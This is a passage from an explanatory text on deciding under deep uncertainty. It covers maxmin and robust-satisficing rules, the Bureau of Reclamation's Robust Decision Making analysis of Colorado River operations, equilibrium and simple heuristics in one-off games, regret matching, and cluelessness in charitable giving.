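Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for a rule that allows such choices. Under this rule, called maxmin expected utility, a person works out the lowest expected utility each option could have under any set of probabilities she cannot rule out, then picks the option for which this is highest. The chance of black could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, so her lowest probability of winning is 1/3 if she bets on red, 0 on black, 2/3 on "black or yellow", and 1/3 on "red or yellow".

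Suppose experts agree that wet and middle futures are equally likely, but put the chance of a dry future anywhere between 10% and 40%. The expected utility of flexible expansion then ranges from 50 to 65, that of the dam from 43 to 52, and that of no expansion from 2 to 53. Under the rule, the agency expands flexibly because that option has the highest minimum. If the experts cannot rule out a 60% chance of a dry future, the minimum for flexible expansion falls to 40, below the dam's 43, and the agency builds the dam.

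Maxmin expected utility becomes ordinary expected utility when the range of probabilities narrows to a single figure, and it becomes maximin when the agency cannot rule out any probabilities. The rule is therefore more cautious when the agency knows less.

Binmore thinks Savage's theory applies only in small worlds, but has proposed extending it to large ones. He gives each uncertain event a lower and an upper probability and values a bet on it by a weighted average of the two. If the lower probability gets more weight, a bet on black is worth less than a bet on red, which accounts for the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. However, Binmore argues that a rational person would weight the two equally. A bet on black would then be worth (0 + 2/3)/2 = 1/3, the same as a bet on red.

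A related rule for whole plans averages each plan's lowest and highest expected utility. If the chance of a dry future is between 10% and 60%, the expected utility of flexible expansion ranges from 40 to 65, and that of the dam from 43 to 58. The averages are 52.5 and 50.5, so an agency using this rule chooses flexible expansion. An agency that compares only the lowest values builds the dam, since 43 is higher than 40.

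Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules depend too much on extreme probabilities. Suppose the agency cannot rule out any probabilities, and compares flexible expansion with a plan that yields 80, 40 and 20 in the three futures. Both plans have a lowest expected utility of 20 and a highest of 80, so both rules rate them as equal. But flexible expansion is better in the future where the other plan yields 40, and just as good in the other two.

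### Robust Decision Making on the Colorado River

All of these rules assume that someone has already drawn up the table, which is most of the work for a real river. Around 2000, Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for doing this work that they called Robust Decision Making. Analysts use a computer to test plans in a very large number of possible futures, find out what makes each plan fail, and use the results to design better plans.

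RAND applied the method to the Colorado River for a 2012 study of supply and demand by the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's large dams. In a 2013 report on this work, David Groves and his colleagues looked for strategies that would make water deliveries more reliable across a wide range of futures. The Bureau has since used related methods to help replace the rules for operating the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. The current rules expire at the end of 2026.

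The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft environmental impact statement for the new rules, explains why the Bureau did not rely on ordinary risk analysis. Hydrologists expect the river to become drier, but they do not know how much or how fast, and they disagree about how likely any particular pattern of flows is. An estimate such as "Lake Powell has a 10% chance of falling too low" depends heavily on the flows analysts assume.

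The Bureau first chose a set of plans and the computer models that would show their effects. One model covered river flows and deliveries, and others covered electricity, water temperature, fish and dust. The Bureau then combined 400 sequences of river flow with three possible starting levels for the reservoirs, and tested each plan against the resulting 1,200 futures, which ran from January 2027 to December 2060. It chose the sequences to cover the range of possibilities with as few gaps as it could, including conditions outside the historical record, and did not try to predict which were likely.

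Next, the Bureau set performance goals, one of which was to keep the surface of Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. That is 10 feet above the lowest level at which the dam can generate electricity. The Bureau ranked the plans by robustness, the percentage of futures in which a plan meets the goal. Choosing the plan that is good enough in the widest range of futures is called robust satisficing. It uses the idea of an aspiration level from Simon's house-seller, but the planner can see all the plans at once.

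In the example with three futures, the choice depends on what counts as good enough. If a plan must yield at least 25, the dam succeeds in all three futures and the other plans in two each. If it must yield at least 60, flexible expansion succeeds in two futures and the other plans in one each.

The Bureau also investigated why each plan failed. It described every future by 15 statistics, such as the flow in the driest single year and the average flow in the driest ten-year period. For each goal, an algorithm looked for the statistic that best predicted whether a plan would fail, and for the value that separated success from failure. One plan, "Supply Driven", was likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. (An acre-foot is the water that covers an acre one foot deep.) The worst ten years on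 record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million, so the plan would probably fail if that drought came back.

This kind of result is useful to people who disagree about the climate. Two state officials, one expecting a wet century and the other a dry one, can both accept that the plan fails in such a drought, and then argue about how likely the drought is.

Finally, analysts use what they have learned to improve the plans, then test them again. The Bureau put a version of its models on a public website where people could design their own rules for the reservoirs. By November 2025 the site's 791 registered users had created 356 strategies, and the results helped shape two of the plans in the draft.

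Robust Decision Making can also use probabilities, but it brings them in at the end. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a 2000 study in which David Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert had too many uncertain quantities to test every combination, so they used an algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations that represented the rest. They judged each policy by its regret, then mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that departs from standard assumptions. Using the tax and subsidy together did best when both probabilities were moderate or high.

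The same method works for the water table. If wet and middle futures are equally likely, flexible expansion has the highest expected utility when the chance of a dry future is below 37.5%, and the dam does when it is above. The agency therefore only has to judge which side of 37.5% the chance falls on, without estimating it exactly.

### What became of the new rules

The method did not produce an agreement. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* page, the Bureau evaluated six plans, but the parties did not reach a consensus on how to run the river in the long term. The Bureau published the final environmental statement on 31 July 2026, and its parent agency, the Interior Department, adopted a decision on 21 August.

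The decision sets limits for the next ten years but leaves the detailed rules open. The department will issue new guidelines every two years until 2036, within fixed ranges for release volumes from Lake Powell, shortages downstream and other matters, according to *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (National Law Review, 2026). The first guidelines, for 2027 and 2028, are meant to keep Lake Powell at 3,510 feet or higher. They also limit Arizona, California and Nevada to a combined 6.25 million acre-feet a year, 1.25 million less than in normal conditions. Nevada and two of its water authorities sued on 24 August, arguing among other things that the department had not considered a reasonable range of alternatives.

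The decision resembles flexible expansion in that the department can adjust the rules as it learns how dry the river has become. But it is weak evidence for Robust Decision Making, because the department cited the states' failure to agree as one reason for acting alone. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) describes a system in which decisions by judges have replaced bargaining between states. The states can use a robustness score to see how often a plan keeps the reservoirs high enough, but not to settle who should give up water to achieve this.

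It also cannot create a good plan where none exists. The Bureau of Reclamation warns in the *Executive Summary* of the final statement that in critically dry futures even large and unprecedented cuts may not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs.

### When the robust plan is also the optimal one

A robust plan can be the same as the plan with the highest expected utility. In 2007, Lempert and Myles Collins compared several ways of choosing a plan in a simple model of a lake. People benefit from activities that pollute the lake, but if pollution passes an unknown threshold, algae choke the water and the lake may never recover. Lempert and Collins looked for the plan with the highest expected utility, a precautionary plan, and three kinds of robust plan. One gave up some performance to be less sensitive to wrong assumptions, one did well enough in a wide range of futures, and one kept options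 open.

The three approaches to robustness led to similar plans. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust plan may be better than the optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and there is a wide enough range of plans to choose from.

The water example illustrates both conditions. If experts put the chance of a dry future between 10% and 30%, and consider wet and middle futures equally likely, flexible expansion has the highest expected utility for every figure in the range, so the agency can pick any of them and maximise. If the range is 10% to 60%, the optimal plan depends on the figure, and an agency that picks the wrong figure can lose a lot. Compared with not expanding, flexible expansion loses 20 in a wet future and gains 120 in a dry one. The choice of plans matters because the agency could not find that compromise with a robust method if flexible expansion were not on the list.

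### Whether counting futures brings probabilities back

Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge to robust satisficing is that using it may involve assigning probabilities, even though it is meant for people who cannot assign them. Choosing the plan that succeeds in the most futures is the same as maximising expected utility with every future treated as equally likely and utility set at 1 for success and 0 for failure. Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta acknowledged this equivalence in 1972, when they proposed an early rule of this kind.

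Both of these hidden assumptions can make the comparison misleading. If success means a benefit of at least 25, no expansion and flexible expansion tie with two successes each, although no expansion yields −100 when it fails and flexible expansion yields 20. The count also depends on how the analysts divide up the possibilities. With a threshold of 60, flexible expansion succeeds in two of the three futures and the dam in one. But the analysts might split the dry future into three versions, in which the drought starts early, starts late or comes and goes. If each option's benefit is the same in all three versions, the dam now succeeds in three of five futures and flexible expansion in two, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

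The Bureau says its scores are for ranking plans and do not measure the likelihood of success. But as the example shows, the ranking can also change with the list of futures. This issue arose on the Colorado after the draft came out, when Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reported complaints from experts and water managers that the flow estimates did not account for future scarcity caused by climate change. If the critics were right, the scores would have made some plans look safer than they were.

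Planners can also count sets of probabilities instead of futures. In 1966 the management scientist Martin Starr proposed that a person who knows nothing about the odds should give equal weight to every possible set of probabilities and choose the option that maximises expected utility for the largest share of them. In the water example, flexible expansion is best for 51% of the possible sets, the dam for 42% and no expansion for 7%.

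But Savage objected that if the weights express how likely each set of probabilities is to be right, the sets can be averaged into one, which can then be used to maximise expected utility. A person who thinks the true chance of a dry future is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, for example, already has a single probability of 40%. In Starr's case, averaging gives each future a probability of one third.

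Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that weights are probabilities only if they apply to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is poor, we should have an imprecise opinion, which the whole set of probabilities represents. On this view, no member of the set is the correct one, so the weights cannot be the members' chances of being correct. They only measure how much of the set supports a plan.

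Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this reply has limits. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. More seriously, the reply does not work if planners count futures, as the Bureau did, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge that the method tacitly assumes probabilities "harder to evade" in that case.

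This criticism applies less to the search for the conditions in which plans fail. The finding that a plan fails in a drought like that of 2012 to 2021 depends somewhat on which futures were tested, because the algorithm needs examples of both success and failure. But the finding does not assume that those futures are equally likely, and people can combine it with whatever probabilities they think reasonable. The Bureau's percentages are best read together with these findings, and are hard to defend as the only basis for choosing a plan.

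### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad's second challenge is that a planner who wants a robust plan has no obvious reason to settle for satisfactory results. Starr's rule is also robust in a sense, since it favours plans that are the best option, not just satisfactory, under many of the possible probabilities.

They defend satisficing by comparing the choice to an election in which each set of probabilities is a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter supports only the plan with the highest expected utility, as in an ordinary election where the candidate with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, because each voter supports every plan whose expected utility is high enough.

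Starr's rule can split votes between similar options, as ordinary elections do. Suppose engineers add a second version of flexible expansion that yields 82, 58 and 20. The two versions divide the support that the original had alone, with 28% for the new version and 24% for the original, and the dam wins with 41%. Under approval voting with a fixed threshold, the new version cannot take votes from the original, because a voter can approve of both.

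This argument works only if the threshold does not depend on which plans are available. Researchers who use Robust Decision Making usually define a satisfactory plan as one with low regret, so their version is open to the same objection as minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They add that a fixed threshold makes more sense for catastrophes. If the planet became uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, people would still call it a catastrophe, even though every policy would have zero regret.

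Another worry is that a planner who accepts any satisfactory plan might choose a dominated one, meaning that some other plan does at least as well in every future and better in at least one. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the planner can use robust satisficing as a first test and then use other reasons to choose among the plans that pass.

These replies give some reason to prefer robust satisficing to Starr's rule, but not to every alternative. Maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities is also immune to vote-splitting, and it needs no threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad themselves see the many other voting methods that use no threshold as a serious obstacle, since some may be better than approval voting.

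Even a fixed threshold is a matter of judgement. If the agency requires an expected utility of 50, flexible expansion is satisfactory for 62.5% of the possible sets of probabilities and the dam for 50%. If it requires 40, the dam is satisfactory for 87.5% and flexible expansion for 83%. The Colorado has a natural threshold, the level of Lake Powell below which the electricity turbines cannot run. Where there is no such physical limit, the choice of threshold may decide which plan comes out ahead.

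### Heuristics for institutions

Mogensen and Thorstad leave open whether robust satisficing is a standard for what makes a choice right or only a practical method for choosing. Thorstad takes the second view in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. He argues that Robust Decision Making and similar methods are heuristics for organisations, much as satisficing is a heuristic for individuals.

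Thorstad argues that these methods leave out a lot, even though they need computer models, teams of experts and months of meetings. Analysts include only the futures that help them compare the plans at hand, and they do not work out everything that could follow from those futures. The Bureau's score, for example, depends on whether Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, not on how far below it falls. The methods also guide how analysts search for plans and build models, whereas a standard for right choice applies only once the options are known.

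On this reading, planners can accept expected utility as the standard without trying to calculate it, as Schwarz argued individuals can. A full probabilistic model could cost more than most institutions can afford, and Thorstad says that reputable consultants often refuse to build one under deep uncertainty because they could not make it reliable. A complicated model may also fit the noise in scarce data, as the savings formula did with ten years of returns.

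This also weakens the first challenge. Planners can use a heuristic that treats futures as equally likely without believing that they are, just as a saver can divide her money equally among funds without believing that the funds are identical. The test of the method is whether it leads to good plans.

There is little direct evidence on whether methods like Robust Decision Making lead to better water plans. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that these methods are recent and that many of the policies they inform will take decades to play out. Existing studies mostly examine how decision-makers use the methods and what they think of them. Conventional forecasts have a poor record under deep uncertainty, which is a reason to look for alternatives but does not show that Robust Decision Making is better than the others. Thorstad argues that the methods suit large institutions, which can pay for them,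 deliberate in groups and face high stakes. This makes them reasonable candidates for a water agency, but it does not show that they lead to better plans than a careful analyst would choose by stating a rough probability for each future, maximising expected utility and checking how much the answer changes when the probabilities do.

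## Playing a game against an opponent you cannot predict

In many decisions, the result depends on another person, who may be trying to guess what the decision-maker will do. Game theory is the study of such decisions. Planning for a drought is different, because the drought does not depend on which plan a water agency chooses.

Suppose Ana runs a food van and must choose between the harbour and the market on Saturday. The owner of a rival van has the same choice, and each has to decide before seeing where the other has gone. The table gives invented figures for their profits, with Ana's first.

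| | Rival at harbour | Rival at market |
|---|---|---|
| Ana at harbour | 50, 60 | 90, 40 |
| Ana at market | 70, 100 | 30, 20 |

If Ana can assign probabilities to where the rival will go, and profit measures her utility, she can treat the rival's choice like the condition of the egg in the omelette problem. At 50:50, the harbour has an expected utility of 70 and the market 50. The market is better only if she is more than 75% sure that the rival will be at the harbour. Game theorists use "best reply" for the option with the highest expected utility given a belief about the opponent. To find it, Ana needs her own profits and a belief about where the rival will go, but not the rival's profits.

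### How equilibrium closes the circle

Ana can try to use the rival's profits to form a belief about where the rival will go. Wherever Ana goes, the rival earns more at the harbour than at the market (60 against 40, or 100 against 20). A rival who wants profit will therefore go to the harbour, and Ana's best reply is the market, where she earns 70. Neither can then gain by changing plans alone, so this pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash.

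Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random with fixed odds. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium, because at least one player would always want to switch. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

Expected utility theory asks Ana to choose the best reply to whatever she believes her opponent will do. Equilibrium adds the condition that both players' beliefs are correct. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig point out in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds* that this does not explain how the players come to hold correct beliefs. People who meet repeatedly may learn them, but someone who plays a game once has to reach them by reasoning.

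### A game with a missing payoff

Suppose Ana does not know the rival's profit when both vans are at the harbour, which was 60 in the table. If it is above 40, nothing changes. If it is 30, the rival prefers to go wherever Ana does not. The game then has three equilibria. In the first, Ana goes to the market and the rival to the harbour. In the second, they swap places, and in the third, both choose at random. Even if Ana knew all the profits, she might still not know which equilibrium the rival expects.

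She could instead reason in steps. A Level-1 player assumes that the opponent chooses at random, and picks the best reply to that. A Level-2 player picks the best reply to a Level-1 opponent, and so on. When the missing figure is 30, Ana goes to the harbour at Level 1, the market at Level 2 and the harbour again at Level 3, and the answer keeps alternating. Her choice therefore depends on where she starts and how many steps she takes.

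To use the equilibrium strategy, she has to estimate the missing figure. The average of the three rival profits she can see is 53, which is above 40, so she would conclude that the rival will go to the harbour and that she should go to the market. If she follows the Level-1 rule, she goes to the harbour and does not need the missing figure.

| Ana's strategy | Profit if rival is at harbour | Profit if rival is at market |
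|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, with the gap filled by 53 (market) | 70 | 30 |
| Best reply to a random opponent (harbour) | 50 | 90 |

If the true figure is 60 and the rival maximises profit, the equilibrium strategy earns 20 more. If the true figure is 30, a rival who expects Ana at the harbour will go to the market, and the equilibrium strategy earns 60 less. Ana should use it only if she is at least 75% confident that the rival will be at the harbour.

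The Level-1 rule maximises expected utility for someone who thinks all the opponent's moves are equally likely, just as dividing savings equally does for a saver who knows nothing that distinguishes her assets. The rule is less reliable when Ana doesn't know one of her own payoffs. If she did not know the profit of 90 and replaced it with 50, the average of her other three profits, the two places would look equally good.

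Economists usually extend equilibrium to games with missing information by having each player assign probabilities to whatever she cannot see. These probabilities must come from a prior that all the players share, so Ana and her rival would have to agree on the odds of each possible figure before either could calculate a strategy, which is a lot to expect of two strangers.

### Why equilibria are hard to find

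Nash's proof established that an equilibrium exists but gave no practical way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) note in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that many methods have been proposed since then, but none has been shown to run in polynomial time. They proved that finding an equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Goldberg (2011) explains in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* that a general mathematical principle guarantees that every problem in this class has a solution. The class also includes finding the prices that balance a market and dividing a cake so that nobody envies anyone else's slice.

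As with the knapsack problem, a fast method for finding equilibria could be used to solve every other problem in the class quickly. Researchers believe that no such method exists, although they are somewhat less confident of this than of P ≠ NP. The original proof covered games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended it to two.

As with the earlier hardness results, small cases such as Ana's can still be solved. This result also does not apply to two-player games of pure conflict such as rock-paper-scissors, for which a fast method exists. But the time needed can rise steeply as the number of options grows. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig estimate that one program needs about two minutes to list every equilibrium of a game with 15 options for each player, and more than eight hours with 20. Listing every equilibrium takes more work than finding one, but a player who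 finds only one does not know whether the opponent has a different one in mind.

### A tournament of simple rules

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules would fail against intelligent opponents, however well they did elsewhere. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another", he wrote. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig tested this with a computer tournament between ten ways of choosing. One was to choose at random and another was to play a Nash equilibrium. The other eight were simpler rules that earlier experiments had found people using:

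- Level-1, Level-2 and Level-3, described above
- Dominance-1, which first rules out any move that is worse for the opponent than some other move whatever happens, and then treats the remaining moves as equally likely
- maximin, the worst-case rule from the water example
- maximax, which picks the option with the highest possible payoff
- social maximum, which aims for the outcome with the highest total for both players
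- equality, which aims for the outcome with the smallest gap between them

In each game, two players simultaneously made one choice each from between 2 and 20 options. The computer drew the payoffs at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The correlation between the two players' payoffs was 0.5 when their interests were aligned, 0 in neutral games and −0.5 when their interests were opposed. The researchers also hid each payoff with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0% to 80%. Players filled the gaps with plausible values, based on the average, spread and correlation of the visible payoffs. They chose as if these values were correct, but received the true payoffs.

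Every rule played every other rule and itself in 25,000 games for each combination of size, correlation and missing information. The table gives the average payoffs of six of the rules over all sizes and amounts of missing information. The first three columns of numbers average over opponents, and the last three show each rule's result against the opponent that was worst for it.

| Rule | Opposed, average | Neutral, average | Aligned, average | Opposed, worst | Neutral, worst | Aligned, worst |
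|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 16.0 | 25.7 | 40.6 | −23.5 | 22.2 | 25.0 |
| Dominance-1 | 16.4 | 26.1 | 40.8 | −21.6 | 21.8 | 24.5 |
| Social maximum | 3.4 | 20.4 | 44.8 | −9.8 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Maximin | 12.5 | 16.5 | 23.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 16.2 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.9 | 18.7 | 43.1 | −8.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Random | −4.3 | 0.9 | 7.3 | −15.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Level-1 and Dominance-1 had the highest average scores in opposed and neutral games. Social maximum had the highest average in aligned games, with equilibrium play close behind. Against the worst opponent, Level-1 and Dominance-1 were again best in neutral and aligned games, but maximin was best in opposed ones. Level-2 and Level-3 use more elaborate reasoning, but their average scores were lower than Level-1's in all three kinds of game.

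Equilibrium play did poorly partly because of how the researchers defined it. They allowed only equilibria in definite moves, because equilibria with random moves take so long to calculate and because people rarely decide important matters at random. If a game had no equilibrium in definite moves, the equilibrium player chose at random. This happened in 21% of opposed games with two options per player, 55% with four and 93% with 20, even when no payoffs were missing. When there were several equilibria, however, the player always used the one with the highest total payoff, which was the assumption most favourable to equilibrium play.

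In games that had an equilibrium without random moves, equilibrium play was among the best rules by average payoff for every degree of shared interest. It still did much worse than Level-1 against the worst opponent, and some simpler rule always came close to its average. The tournament therefore supports simple rules over this restricted form of equilibrium play. It doesn't show how equilibrium play with random moves would have done when the players' interests are opposed, which is where being unpredictable matters most.

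Missing payoffs hurt equilibrium play for the same reason that short records hurt Markowitz's formula. Changing one payoff can create or remove an equilibrium, as in Ana's game, but it has little effect on the average of a whole row, which Level-1 uses to choose. With 20% of payoffs missing in opposed games, the equilibrium player made the same choice as with full information less than 20% of the time, while Level-1 changed its choice far less often.

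People's behaviour in the laboratory matches these results fairly well. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig list 11 analyses of one-off games. Level-1 was the most common rule in six of them, including one tie, and equilibrium play was not the most common in any. In 2004 Camerer, Ho and Chong calculated how much more participants would have earned by using various theories to predict their opponents and then choosing the best reply. Equilibrium predictions would usually have added less than predictions from a theory with several levels of reasoning, and would sometimes have reduced earnings.

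### Learning from regret

The tournament players met once, so they could not learn from earlier rounds. In a repeated game, a player can use past results to choose her next move, even if she has no theory about her opponent. Hart and Mas-Colell propose a rule for doing this, regret matching, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Regret here is measured over rounds already played, unlike the regret of a water plan, which measured what the plan could lose in possible futures.

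Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a player's rock has just lost to paper. Scissors would have won, earning 1 instead of −1, so her regret for scissors is 2. Paper would have drawn, so her regret for paper is 1. Her regret for rock is 0 because she played it. In the simplest form of the rule, she chooses her next move with probabilities proportional to these regrets, so she plays scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3.

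She then keeps a running total for each move k:

R(k) = Σ (what k would have earned that round − what she did earn)

If she plays scissors next and loses to rock, she adds 1 to the total for rock, 2 for paper and nothing for scissors. The totals are now 1, 3 and 2, so her probabilities for the third round are 1/6 for rock, 1/2 for paper and 1/3 for scissors. Moves with negative totals get no probability, and if no total is positive she may play anything.

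Hart and Mas-Colell state that, in the long run, a player who uses regret matching earns at least as much per round as she would have earned by playing any single move every time, whatever her opponent does. If the opponent chooses with fixed odds, this matches what she could get by maximising expected utility. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best reply is paper, which earns 0.25 a round on average. Regret matching also earns 0.25 in the long run, although the player never estimates the odds.

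### How a rule without beliefs reaches equilibrium

If both players use the rule in rock-paper-scissors, the share of rounds in which each plays each move approaches a third. If one player, Ben, instead settled at 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, his opponent could earn 0.1 a round by always playing paper. The rule ensures that she would earn at least that much, so Ben would lose at least 0.1 a round. But at least one of his three moves would have broken even or better if he had played it every time, because their average results against any mixture add up to zero. Ben's regret would therefore not shrink, which the rule prevents.

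The same reasoning works in other two-player games of pure conflict, where average play approaches the equilibrium strategies. For games in general, Hart and Mas-Colell use a version in which a player compares alternatives only with her last move. If she last played rock, she calculates how much more she would have earned by playing paper, or scissors, in all the rounds where she played rock. She switches with a probability proportional to the gain, and otherwise stays with rock. If every player does this, the frequencies of the combinations of moves converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

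In a correlated equilibrium, players may act on shared or related signals, and none gains by departing from the action assigned to their signal. Suppose Ana's rival earns only 30 when both vans are at the harbour. The two owners could agree that Ana takes the harbour on sunny days and the market on cloudy ones, while the rival does the opposite. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but this arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the owners' choices are not independent.

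In regret matching, the shared history of play can serve as the signal. A player has no regrets if, for each move she made, no other move would have earned her more over the rounds in which she made it. The players reach a correlated equilibrium when none of them has regrets, because the record of play then meets the definition of one. They don't need beliefs about each other because the record already reflects how their opponents behave.

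Hart and Mas-Colell do not claim that play always reaches a Nash equilibrium. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are simple linear inequalities, but the set of Nash equilibria has a much more complicated structure, and they don't expect any simple rule to find a Nash equilibrium in every game. The frequencies may also keep moving within the set of correlated equilibria instead of settling on one.

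Learning can also be slow. For a more elaborate version of the rule, expected regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. No method can guarantee a faster rate. The rule is little help to someone who will play only a few times.

However, it can work with very little information. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* adapts it for players who know only their own options and the payoffs they have received, not how many opponents they have or what those opponents did. To estimate what another move would have earned, such a player uses her payoffs from the rounds in which she played it.

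### Whether an opponent can exploit a simple rule

An opponent who knows the rule a player follows may be able to exploit it. Level-1 is vulnerable because it always makes the same choice in the same game, and a Level-2 player chooses the best reply to it. In opposed games, Level-1 scored −23.5 against its worst opponent, below the −15.3 for choosing at random, so Sterelny was right about this case. The weakness was mainly in larger games, and Level-1 did fairly well when each player had five options or fewer.

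Maximin protects against such opponents but earns much less elsewhere. In aligned games it averaged 23.7, against 40.6 for Level-1. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ranked the rules across all possible mixtures of opponents. On a scale from 0 to 100, Dominance-1 scored 86 in opposed games, Level-1 79 and maximin 68. Level-1 is therefore reasonable for a player who has no idea whom she will meet, but poor in a large opposed game against someone who has studied her.

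The mixture of opponents could also change as people learn. If many players use Level-1 in games that reward outsmarting others, some will gain by switching to Level-2, and others can then gain by switching to Level-3. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig expect Level-1 to remain important in many settings, but their tournament did not let rules spread or die out according to their success.

Regret matching is harder to exploit, even though anyone who has watched the game can calculate the player's probabilities. If she opens with rock and loses to paper, she will next play scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3, so her opponent can expect to win 1/3 in the next round by playing rock. But if he keeps playing rock, her regret for paper grows and she plays it more often. The long-run guarantee applies even if the opponent knows the rule, as long as he cannot see her move before making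 his own. In rock-paper-scissors, some fixed move would always have at least broken even over the rounds played, so her average loss per round must shrink towards zero.

Hart and Mas-Colell acknowledge that the version for general games, in which players tend to repeat their last move, lacks this protection. An opponent who knows the rule can keep the player's regrets from disappearing. A more complicated version restores the guarantee, but the player must solve a system of equations before every round.

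Even the full guarantee has a limit, because it takes the opponent's past moves as given, without accounting for how he would have responded if the player had moved differently. Suppose Ana and her rival each earn 60 a week if both charge high prices and 30 if both charge low ones. If only one charges a low price, that owner earns 80 and the other 10. After a week of high prices, Ana sees that a low price would have earned her 20 more, so she follows regret matching and cuts her price, and her rival does the same. From then on, a high price would have earned each of them less in every round, so they have no regrets about their low prices and keep them, each earning 30 a week instead of 60.

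Tit for tat, a simple rule that did well in Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated games around 1980, avoids this result. Ana would start with a high price and then copy whatever the rival did the week before. A rival who undercuts her once and then returns to a high price earns 80 and then 10, whereas two weeks of high prices would have earned 120. The rival therefore does best to keep prices high for as long as the game is likely to continue, so in this game Ana benefits from being predictable.

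## Giving to charity when the long-run effects cannot be foreseen

A donor may never learn most of what her gift did, unlike a player in a repeated game, who sees how each round turns out. If she pays for bed nets that protect children from malaria, for example, more of those children will grow up and have children of their own. A larger population could speed up economic growth, but it could use up resources or make the country less stable. These later effects could easily matter more than the lives the nets save, and nobody can predict them with any confidence.

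Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. James Lenman used it in 2000 to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the problem affects anyone who thinks consequences matter at all, but that some versions are much less serious than others.

### Why some unknown effects cancel out

Greaves starts with the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when some of them conceive a child and therefore which child they have. That child and its descendants will do things over thousands of years that would not have been done if a different child had been born.

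Greaves argues that these effects do not fade with time, because the difference between two children's lives is already likely to be greater than the benefit of getting across a road, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. The good and bad effects will not cancel out exactly either. If each of 100 independent effects is equally likely to add or subtract 1, the total will be about 8 away from zero on average. With 10,000 effects, it will be about 80 away. Helping the old lady therefore has only about a 50% chance of turning out better than walking on.

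Helping can still have the higher expected utility. The helper has no more reason to think that helping will lead to the birth of a dictator than that walking on will. If she gives both possibilities the same probability, the possible dictator lowers the expected utility of both acts equally. Effects like this cancel out in expectation, though not in fact, so she can decide by the effects she can foresee.

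This argument depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give two possibilities the same probability if they have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, and it can lead to contradictions because the probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, as the count of futures did in the water example. Greaves considers this much less of a problem than Lenman does. The dependence would be harmless, for example, if people could always tell which division was the natural one.

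Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness and the bed nets case complex cluelessness. The donor has some reason to think that the nets will help later generations and some reason to think that they will harm them, but she does not know how to weigh these reasons against each other. Her evidence is not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does not apply and she cannot assume that the long-run effects cancel out. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) point out in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that Greaves's examples of complex cluelessness include everyday choices, such as how much to spend on clothes and whether to give up caffeine. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make even the old lady's case a problem.

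### One gift under three rules

Suppose a donor is choosing between two gifts. Gift A does 10 units more good than gift B in the near term. In the long run, A turns out to be either 1,000 units better than B or 1,000 units worse. If p is the probability that it turns out better, A's expected advantage is

10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 990.

| Probability that A is better in the long run | Expected advantage of A over B |
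|---|---|
| 0.40 | −190 |
| 0.49 | −10 |
| 0.50 | +10 |
| 0.60 | +210 |

If the donor has a single probability, she can maximise expected utility by choosing A when p is above 0.495 and B when it is below. But suppose her evidence shows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. The philosopher John Broome would advise her to keep to expected value and do her best with the probabilities. She might then settle on 0.50 and choose A, or on 0.49 and choose B, although her evidence supports neither figure over the other. Thorstad and Mogensen object that this makes her decision depend on differences too small for people to judge.

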